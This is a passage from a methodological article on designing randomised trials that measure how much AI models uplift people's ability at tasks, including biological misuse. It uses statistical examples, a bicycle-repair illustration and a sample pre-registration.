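Drug trials deal with carry-over by waiting until the first drug has left the body, but people don't forget a useful technique in two weeks. Carry-over is also difficult to test for, because the test compares the two groups' total scores, which are affected by the differences between experts that the design was meant to remove.

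A better precaution is to choose two tasks that need different knowledge, and to randomise which one each expert does with the model in case one task is harder. The tasks still have to be similar enough that experts who do well on one tend to do well on the other. The team can also publish the first session's results separately, since carry-over cannot have affected them, though that estimate will be rough if there are few experts.

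### Standing in for an attacker

Volunteers do not want to cause harm, however skilled they are. Paskov and colleagues point out that stand-ins such as students and professionals differ systematically from real adversaries in their motives, incentives and constraints. Cost can also lead researchers to use stand-ins in harmless fields. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

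Motivation biases the measured uplift only if it changes how much the model helps. It probably does, because determined people keep trying. Suppose each independent attempt at a task has a 5 per cent chance of success without a model and 10 per cent with one.

| Attempts before giving up | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 9 points |
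| 10 | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| 50 | 92% | 99% | 7 points |

A trial whose volunteers give up after two attempts would badly understate the uplift for someone who makes ten attempts and slightly overstate it for someone who makes fifty. The most persistent attackers need the model least because they would probably succeed without it. A team that logs every attempt can estimate the chance of success per attempt and use it to calculate uplift at different levels of persistence, though that chance may rise as people learn.

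Paying participants can make them somewhat more persistent. Active Site paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol, which seems to have rewarded staying in the study more than succeeding at the tasks. A bonus for success would better reproduce an attacker's single-mindedness, but it would also increase the temptation to cheat. Active Site also forbade participants from studying the tasks outside their sessions, although a determined person would surely do so.

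Attackers can also work in teams, whereas Active Site's participants worked alone. Suppose one person in five can manage the hardest step. About half of randomly formed teams of three will include such a person (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). If a model gave everyone that ability, the share able to pass the step would rise by 80 percentage points for individuals but only 51 for teams. But a team can put one member in charge of the model and learn to use it better than a lone novice would.

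Ethics rules limit how closely study participants can resemble real attackers. Researchers cannot recruit people who intend harm, and they must let volunteers stop at any time. Active Site told recruits that they could withdraw without losing pay for time already spent. Review boards are also wary of rewards large enough to make people ignore risks. Active Site therefore warned that its results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

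No data connect volunteers to attackers, so someone has to judge how far results from one apply to the other. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended asking experts and decision-makers, before a study begins, how well its tasks represent real-world ones and recording what they expect the results to imply. Parry, Williams and colleagues did something similar for Active Site's trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

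The forecasters also estimated the risk of an outbreak under hypothetical study results. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of participants succeeded at the core tasks and 1.3 per cent if half did, so a tenfold rise in success roughly quadrupled the estimated risk. This fits the view that novices account for only part of the danger. The definition of an outbreak also included laboratory accidents.

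Even specialists can get such judgements badly wrong, since people who have long known how to do something may misjudge how hard it is to learn. The 17 virologists in the survey expected 30 per cent of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone, but 6.6 per cent did.

### Skill with AI

A participant's skill with AI affects uplift separately from their knowledge of the subject. A student who knows no biology may be better at getting answers from a chatbot than a good biologist who writes poor prompts. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested screening recruits for this skill, training them in it, taking it into account when assigning participants to groups, or adjusting for it in the analysis.

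Screening and training participants both change whom the result applies to. A trial that admits only experienced users estimates the effect on experienced users. Training everyone before randomisation keeps the comparison fair, but the estimate then applies to people who have had that training. Active Site's course was general. Teaching participants to photograph their cells or an unfamiliar machine and ask the model about the photos would have brought them closer to how a practised user works.

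Stratified randomisation makes the groups more alike without changing the research question. Researchers sort people by skill and then randomise within each level. Suppose ten of 40 participants are heavy users of AI. If the participants were split at random into two equal groups, at least seven of the ten would land in the same group more than one time in four. Stratifying by AI use would put five in each. Active Site, for practical reasons, stratified only by whether people preferred mornings or afternoons, although its groups turned out to be well balanced.

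None of these methods accounts for what people will learn after the trial, though reweighting can give a rough projection. If 80 per cent of potential users are beginners today and 30 per cent will be in two years, average uplift in the earlier example will rise from 3.6 to 7.6 points even if the model does not improve. This assumes that today's beginners will come to resemble today's experienced users, who may have taken up AI early because they were keener or more able. The gap between the groups could also narrow, since newer models work better with poor prompts.

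Randomising the learning itself would be more reliable. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of their recruits several months of practice with AI on unrelated work, then randomise access to the model within each half. The difference in uplift between the halves would be the effect of practice. Repeating a trial with the same people six months later would not isolate this effect because, as one interviewee told Paskov and colleagues, the world would have changed in the meantime.

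### Rare successes among many attempts

Average effects matter most when each success counts for about the same and many people succeed. In catastrophic misuse, one success may be enough. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
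| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 86% |

The uplift is only a tenth of a percentage point, but it raises the chance of a catastrophe by 23 points. No trial of a few hundred people could detect it. With 150 people in each group, there is about a 64 per cent chance that nobody in either group would succeed. A trial would need about 23,500 people per group, according to the formula for two success rates in the previous section.

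Zero successes in a study do not rule out a real risk. If none of 150 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 2 per cent (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit is roughly 3 ÷ 150). At that rate, 1,000 attempts would produce about 20 successes.

A small average uplift can also reflect a large benefit to a few people. Suppose a model gives one person in a hundred a 50 per cent chance of success and does nothing for the rest. The average uplift is half a percentage point. A trial of 150 people per group would include one or two such people in the model group, and an analyst would probably dismiss a single success as luck. Recruiting more of the people most likely to succeed makes such an effect easier to find, provided the team weights the results by how common those people are.

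Researchers can also measure each step separately, since more people complete a single step than the whole task, and multiply the success rates. Five steps at 25 per cent each give an overall rate of about 0.1 per cent, and five at 29 per cent give about 0.2 per cent. Telling 25 per cent from 29 per cent on a single step takes about 1,900 people per group, far fewer than the 23,500 needed to compare the overall rates directly, but still more than any laboratory trial has recruited. The product will be too low if people who succeed at one step tend to succeed at the others, as happened with Active Site's tasks.

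Attempts that rely on the same model may not be independent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the model gives everyone wrong advice on a crucial step, in which case every attempt fails. If the advice is right, 0.4 per cent of attempts succeed. The average success rate is still 0.2 per cent, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 49 per cent, compared with 86 per cent if the attempts were independent. Correcting that advice, perhaps in the next version of the model, would raise the chance to 98 per cent.

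## Choosing the causal pathway and what participants may do

If a model gives everyone the same wrong advice on one crucial step, good advice on the other steps makes little difference. A trial that records only success or failure cannot show which step was responsible. Before recruiting anyone, a team should therefore list the steps through which it expects the model to change the outcome and decide what participants may do at each one.

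### Writing the pathway down

For most tasks the causal pathway has the same basic form:

access → use → correct advice → understanding → action → outcome

Each arrow is a claim that could be false, so each needs a measurement. One harmless example is a task in which novices try to repair a bicycle whose gears slip.

| Link | Claim | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Access → use | People ask the model about the bicycle | Chat logs |
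| Use → correct advice | Its replies identify the fault | A mechanic's marking of the replies |
| Correct advice → understanding | People can name the fault and the remedy | A short form that both groups fill in |
| Understanding → action | They work on the right part | Video and a list of parts used |
| Action → outcome | The gears stop slipping | A riding test |

The model might raise performance by explaining how the gears work, helping people find the fault when a first repair fails, or saving them time searching. It might also encourage them to keep trying. This bypasses the middle steps of the pathway, because people who keep trying may find the fault alone, even if the model's advice was useless.

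The model can also lower performance. Its advice may be wrong, people may follow it even when they can see that the bicycle isn't behaving as the model described, and a long conversation leaves less time for the repair. A trial of access measures the net effect of all these pathways, so the team should write down the harmful ones as well.

The steps to include in the pathway depend on the theory behind the study. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, give the example of parents who decide to have a child vaccinated against flu. A virologist would look at the antibodies the child develops, while a social scientist might look at the consent form, since reading about the risks could put parents off the second dose. A biologist and a psychologist might likewise draw different pathways for the same uplift study, and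 each would record things the other would miss.

### A chain of five steps

Suppose that, without a model, the repair has five steps. Novices must find a relevant guide, identify the fault, choose the right part, fit it and adjust the gears. Of those who reach each step, the proportions who complete it are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5. The overall success rate is then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.076, or about 7.6 per cent

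How much a model adds depends on where it helps.

| Change | Overall success |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| First step perfected (0.9 to 1.0) | 8.4% |
| Fourth step doubled (0.3 to 0.6) | 15.1% |
| First two steps each up by 0.1, last step down by 0.1 | 7.6% |

Perfecting a step that people already complete 90 per cent of the time can multiply overall success by at most 1.11, while perfecting the fourth step would multiply it by 3.3. This is why Aguirre and colleagues advise measuring uplift on bottleneck tasks.

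In the last row, a trial would find no uplift, even though the model changed how well people did at three of the five steps. It helped them find a guide and identify the fault but made them worse at the final adjustment, perhaps because they trusted its instructions over what they could see. A later model that fixed only this weakness would raise overall success to 9.5 per cent.

Measuring each step separately would reveal this, but the easiest effects to detect may matter least. By the usual formula, a study needs about 75 people per group to detect the first step's improvement from 90 to 100 per cent, but about 16,300 per group to detect the resulting change in overall success from 7.6 to 8.4 per cent. A team that measured only the first step could report a highly statistically significant result with almost no practical effect.

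The multiplication also assumes that changing one step does not affect success rates at later steps. But people who pass the first step only with the model's help may do worse later on, so the 8.4 per cent is probably too high.

### What participants may do

The same people with the same model can show different uplift under different rules. Paskov and colleagues found that teams often have to restrict what participants may do to make a study feasible. They consider this defensible only if the team states the restrictions clearly and matches them to the research question. One interviewee, who was designing a cybersecurity study, worried about losing realism: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

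Time limits affect the result even when the model helps everyone equally. Suppose the time people need for a repair without a model is spread evenly between four and eight hours, and the model saves each person an hour. With a three-hour limit, nobody finishes. With a five-hour limit, 50 per cent finish with the model and 25 per cent without it. With an eight-hour limit, everyone finishes and the uplift is zero again. If the team sets a long limit and records when each person finishes, it can estimate uplift at every shorter limit, although people might work differently if they knew they had less time.

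The number of attempts matters in a similar way. In the five-step chain, allowing three independent attempts at the fourth step would raise overall success without a model from 7.6 to 16.6 per cent. A model that doubled the chance of success on each of those attempts would raise it to 23.6 per cent. The uplift is still about seven percentage points, but the ratio of success with the model to success without it falls from 2 to 1.4.

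Rules about purchases determine whether participants have to choose their materials. If the researchers give everyone the right bicycle part, the model cannot help people choose it or lead them to buy the wrong one. If participants have to buy the part from a small budget, each mistake uses up a larger share of their money, which makes good advice more valuable.

What participants may do includes getting feedback on their work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, participants could send in DNA samples every day and receive the sequencing results within 24 hours. This helps people discover that a model's advice was wrong, but it also gives a capable model results to interpret, so it could increase or reduce the uplift.

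Many studies forbid help from other people, as Active Site did by blocking email and messaging, but an attacker would face no such rule. A more realistic design would give both groups every tool and contact that people normally have, and vary only access to the model. The difference between the groups would still measure what the model adds. However, someone who answers a participant's question might consult a chatbot, which would bring AI into the comparison group. Replies from strangers also vary in quality and speed, so the trial would need more participants. One compromise is to provide a single adviser who answers a fixed number of questions from each participant without using AI.

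A study's rules can affect who reaches the later steps. Active Site had planned to require participants to pass a test of measuring liquids before starting the other tasks. So few passed at first that it introduced an easier standard on the second day, and it let everyone who still hadn't met that standard by day 10 move on. Without the change, an introductory exercise might have prevented the trial from measuring much else. Participants could also choose which of the available tasks to work on, and Active Site released the tasks at different times. It acknowledges that, as a result, it can't cleanly separate the model's effect on an individual task from the effects of timing and choice.

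### One bicycle and two ways to repair it

Restricting the method can make measured uplift too high or too low. Suppose people can stop the gears slipping by adjusting the mechanism or replacing it. Adjustment is cheap but hard to get right without advice. Replacement is simpler, and the model helps with it only a little. If both methods are allowed, everyone chooses the one more likely to work for them.

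| Methods allowed | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Adjustment only | 20% | 80% | +60 points |
| Replacement only | 60% | 65% | +5 points |

Forbidding replacement triples the measured uplift, because it takes away the comparison group's best method. Forbidding adjustment hides most of the uplift, because it takes away the method that the model makes effective. In general, when people choose the best route open to them,

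uplift = best success rate with the model − best success rate without it

Forbidding a route can lower performance with the model, without it, or both. The trial overstates the uplift of unrestricted access if performance without the model falls more, and understates it if performance with the model falls more.

People do not always choose the better method, and the model may influence their choice. A weaker model might raise the success rate from 20 to only 50 per cent for adjustment, and from 60 to 65 per cent for replacement. If it led everyone to try adjustment instead of replacement, success would fall from 60 to 50 per cent. Separate trials of the two methods would both show that the model helps, and only a trial that allows both methods could detect that people free to choose do worse with it.

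A null result for one pathway is therefore weak evidence about the others. In the table, a trial of replacement alone would probably be too small to detect a five-point gain, and researchers might report that the model does not help people repair bicycles. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues similarly warned that researchers studying misuse have to pick one route and may then forget the ones they left out. For instance, RAND's trial of chatbots for cyberattacks did not rule out the success that Sperisen and colleagues later had with newer models running as agents.

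Conversely, a large uplift on one route adds no danger if attackers already have a better route that works without the model, which also matters for safety thresholds. With the weaker model, a trial of adjustment alone would measure an uplift of 30 points, but the real gain would be five points for anyone who sensibly stuck with replacement.

A small pilot in which people choose their own route can help a team decide which routes to test. If people with the model choose a different route from those without it, a trial restricted to either route will give a misleading estimate. The final report should list the routes the team considered but did not test.

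### Records and extra groups

Records of how people worked are the easiest evidence to collect about a pathway. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that observations of how participants use a system should count as a "co-equal outcome" alongside the measurements. They reason that nobody yet uses such studies to make a simple go or no-go decision, so a detailed account is more useful than a single number. This argument is weaker where a developer has set a threshold for release.

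These records should cover the same decisions in both groups, as the transcripts from Active Site's trial showed. Even then, people who received good advice may also have been better at asking for it.

Researchers can find out what a link contributes by adding a group in which they change that link. Suppose 40 per cent of people repair the bicycle with the internet alone and 45 per cent with the model. In a third group, a mechanic watches the conversation and corrects the model's mistakes, and 65 per cent succeed. In a fourth, people are coached to describe a fault and ask follow-up questions, and 48 per cent succeed. If people were assigned to the groups at random, correcting the advice adds 20 percentage points and coaching adds three, so wrong advice is the greater obstacle on this task.

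Changing only one link is difficult. Coaching may also make people more determined, so the other groups should have a session of the same length on an unrelated subject. If the mechanic checks each reply before the participant sees it, the delay uses up working time. Sending a correction afterwards avoids the delay, but the participant may already have acted on the mistake. People may also trust the model more when they know someone is checking it. The team should therefore measure whether the other links changed too.

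Such a group can also show that a link is not the bottleneck. In the five-step chain, perfect advice on which part to choose would raise overall success only from 7.6 to 10.8 per cent, because most people would still fail to fit the part.

### What mediation analysis assumes

Extra groups are expensive, so researchers often try to work out the mechanism from an ordinary two-group trial. Mediation analysis divides a treatment's effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and a part that does not. In the bicycle trial, the mediator, M, could be whether someone diagnoses the fault correctly.

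Write M(1) for the diagnosis a person would make with the model and M(0) for the one they would make without it. Y(1, M(0)) is the result they would get with the model if they nevertheless made the diagnosis they would have made without it. In the terms that Imai and colleagues use,

- effect through diagnosis = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]
- effect by other routes = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

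The two add up to the uplift. But nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)), since a person who has the model makes the diagnosis they would make with it, not the one they would make without it.

Imai and colleagues prove that researchers can still estimate both parts under an assumption called sequential ignorability. It requires access to the model to be as good as random among people with the same measured characteristics. It also requires the mediator to be as good as random among people with the same access and the same measured characteristics. Randomising access meets the first requirement but not the second, because researchers do not randomly assign who diagnoses the fault correctly.

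Choosing the causal pathway can go badly wrong. In one example, half of the participants are good with their hands. Everyone ends up replacing the whole gear mechanism, so a correct diagnosis makes no difference to the repair.

| | Handy people | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis without the model | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Correct diagnosis with the model | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Successful repair, with or without the model | 80% | 20% | 50% |

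The model has no effect on repairs by any route. But within the model group, 65 per cent of those who diagnose the fault correctly succeed in the repair, compared with 27.5 per cent of those who do not, because handy people are better at both diagnosis and repair. An analyst who ignored this would multiply the 37.5-point gap by the 20-point improvement in diagnosis and wrongly conclude that better diagnosis raised success by 7.5 points. Since the total uplift is zero, the analyst would also have to conclude, again wrongly, that the model lowered success by 7.5 points in some other way.

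Measuring handiness before the trial and adjusting for it would solve the problem here, but the same approach would not work if the hidden cause were a result of using the model. For instance, the model might save time, and people with more time left might both diagnose and repair better. Imai and colleagues point out that their proof fails in such cases, even if the researchers measure the variable.

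Their main example comes from political psychology. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley showed each of 136 students one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. The researchers believed that the report affected students' tolerance of the rally by changing how much they cared about public order. They could randomise which report students saw, but not how much students cared about public order. Conservative students might have cared more about it, and some might also have been more sympathetic to the Klan.

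Even if researchers randomise the mediator as well, they need a further assumption, such as that the treatment has the same effect whatever the value of the mediator (*Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects*, 2024). In the bicycle example, the model's help with fitting a part would have to benefit someone with the wrong diagnosis as much as someone with the right one. That is implausible, because clear instructions for fixing the wrong fault are useless.

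*Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (Bullock, Green and Ha, 2010) is similarly discouraging. It supports experiments on mediators but warns that they cannot overcome certain threats that arise mainly in mediation analysis. One such threat is that effects differ between people. Suppose the model improves diagnosis by 40 points for half of the participants, whose repairs don't depend on diagnosis. For the other half, a correct diagnosis would raise success by 40 points, but the model does not improve their diagnosis. Both effects average 20 points across all participants, so multiplying the averages gives a mediated effect of four points, although the true effect is zero.

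An experiment that sets the mediator can answer a simpler question. Chetty and Imai (2025), in *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms*, describe the controlled direct effect, which compares people with and without the treatment while holding the mediator at a fixed value. Researchers would tell everyone what was wrong with the bicycle, then randomise access to the model. This would measure how much the model helps once people know the fault, which is often what a team wants to know. The result applies to people who were told the fault, who may understand it less well than people who diagnosed it themselves.

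Other methods replace the doubtful assumption with a different one. *Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability* (Small, 2011) examines an approach that uses characteristics measured before the trial. If the model improves diagnosis much more for beginners than for hobbyists, analysts can check whether the effect on repairs differs in the same way. The key assumption is that these characteristics do not alter the model's direct effect or the effect of a correct diagnosis, but in an uplift study, experience probably alters both.

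Because researchers cannot test sequential ignorability directly, Imai and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which shows how far the estimate would change if a hidden variable affected both the mediator and the outcome. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) develops the idea for trials that randomize the treatment but not the mediator, and notes that such variables are often the main threat in these trials. If modest hidden differences in skill could explain the whole mediated effect, researchers have reason to run another trial rather than treat the analysis as an explanation of the first. For most uplift studies, adding a group that changes one link in the causal pathway gives better evidence than a mediation analysis of two groups.

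### An early design guide

In May 2024, four months after RAND and OpenAI published their studies of attack plans, *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for designing "human interaction evaluations". These are studies of how people work with a model, what results they get, or both. They include randomised trials, small user studies and analyses of real conversations. The framework has three stages.

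In the first stage, researchers state the real-world question and decide whether to measure absolute, marginal or residual risk. Absolute risk is the risk from using the model at all. Marginal risk, which corresponds to uplift, is the additional risk compared with an alternative such as a search engine. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards.

The second stage describes the context, including who might cause or suffer harm, who the users are, which model and tools they have, and how they work with it. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish several modes of interaction, including "assistance", in which the model supports a person who is doing the task, and "direction", in which the person instructs the model to do it. The mode changes the causal pathway, because someone who delegates the whole task may succeed without understanding any of it.

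In the third stage, researchers choose whether to measure the outcome, the interaction trace (a log of what the person and the model did), or both. Measures can be objective, such as accuracy or the number of queries, or subjective, such as satisfaction.

Ibrahim and colleagues also reviewed 21 existing evaluations. Most examined people who read a model's output or had an open-ended conversation with it, and few examined assistance or collaboration. Most also tested only one model or one type of task. Uplift studies fill the gap the review identified, although its sample was not systematic because the team added ten of the studies from its own knowledge and suggestions.

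One of their two worked examples concerns over-reliance when managers use a model to choose job candidates. The proposed measures include follow-up queries, regret about the decision and the "weight of advice". A common definition of the last is

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) ÷ (model's rating − first rating)

If a manager rates a candidate 40, sees the model's rating of 80 and changes the rating to 70, the weight on the model's advice is 0.75, because the manager moved 30 of the 40 points towards the model's rating. A high weight is useful when the model is right but a sign of over-reliance when it is wrong, so the researchers would compare the two cases.

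The comparison group in this example is flawed because its managers would make decisions without any advice. Researchers therefore could not calculate how much weight those managers give to advice, or tell whether the model causes more over-reliance than another tool would. Elsewhere in the paper, Ibrahim and colleagues define the marginal risk of over-reliance by comparing a model with other decision-making tools. A comparison group that used one of those tools would fit that definition better.

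The framework is a good checklist for describing a study, but it leaves out much of what determines the estimate. It covers one person working with one model, and by design it excludes user training and statistical analysis. It also has no separate step for deciding what else participants may use, or for writing down the links between using a model and succeeding at the task.

### A worked pre-registration

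*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers a one-sentence description of a trial to the label "human uplift study". A pre-registration can start with that description and then add the causal pathway and the action space. The following example is for the bicycle repair.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Question | A randomised trial estimating the effect of access to one dated version of a chatbot on repairing slipping gears, for adults new to the task, compared with internet search without AI features |
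| Participants | 525 adults who have never adjusted or replaced bicycle gears |
| Groups | 175 with the internet only, 175 with the internet and the model, and 175 with both plus a mechanic's live corrections to the model's replies |
| Assignment | By an independent statistician, stratified by how often people use chatbots |
| Task | One of four prepared faults, in equal numbers in each group |
| Pathway | The model helps people to identify the fault, so they work on the right part and the gears stop slipping |
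| Possible harms | Wrong diagnosis, too much trust in the model, time lost in conversation |
| Action space | Three hours, a standard tool kit, £40 for parts, any method of repair, unlimited attempts, read-only forums, and two questions to a shop assistant who does not use AI |
| Primary outcome | No slipping when a mechanic, unaware of the person's group, rides through every gear twice |
| Process records | Chats, searches, purchases, completion times, and a form after 45 minutes on which everyone names the fault |
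| Primary analysis | Intention-to-treat difference in success between the model and internet-only groups, with a 95 per cent confidence interval; people who leave count as failures |
| Secondary analyses | Effect of the corrections compared with the model alone; effect of access on naming the fault |
| Exploratory analysis | Mediation through naming the fault, with a sensitivity analysis |
| Predicted success | 40 per cent with the internet, 55 per cent with the model, 70 per cent with corrections |

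With 175 people per group, the trial has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting each predicted 15-point difference at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The stricter threshold of 0.005 would require about 295 per group for the primary comparison.

These calculations depend on estimates of the success rates, and Active Site greatly overestimated the rates when planning its own trial. The bicycle team should therefore first try the task on about 20 people working without the model, and change the faults if hardly anyone or nearly everyone succeeds. This pilot would give only a rough estimate. For example, if eight of the 20 succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent.

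Other teams could copy how Active Site assigned people to groups. Its statistician used numbers from a public source of randomness, and the team registered beforehand exactly when it would take them, so anyone could check that nobody had chosen a convenient allocation. The team registered the main design before participants started and the detailed analysis plan later, while the analysts still did not know who was in which group. Registering both before the start would be better, because even blinded analysts may notice that success is rarer than expected and adjust their plans.

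The bicycle team should also commit to how it will interpret the likely patterns of results.

| Result | Planned interpretation |
|---|---|
| The model improves both diagnosis and repair | Consistent with the pathway, though the model may also have helped in other ways |
| The model improves diagnosis but not repair | The main obstacle probably comes later, such as fitting the part |
| The model improves neither, but corrections improve repair | Wrong advice limits the uplift |
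| Neither the model nor the corrections improve repair | Better advice of this kind does not remove the main obstacle for these people under these rules |

The team will conclude that the model or the corrections brought no important improvement only if the whole confidence interval lies below 15 points. If it doesn't, the team will call the result inconclusive. If the true effect is zero, a trial of this size has about a four in five chance of producing an interval entirely below 15 points. If the provider withdraws the chosen model version partway through, the team will stop recruiting, analyse everyone already assigned and report the smaller sample.
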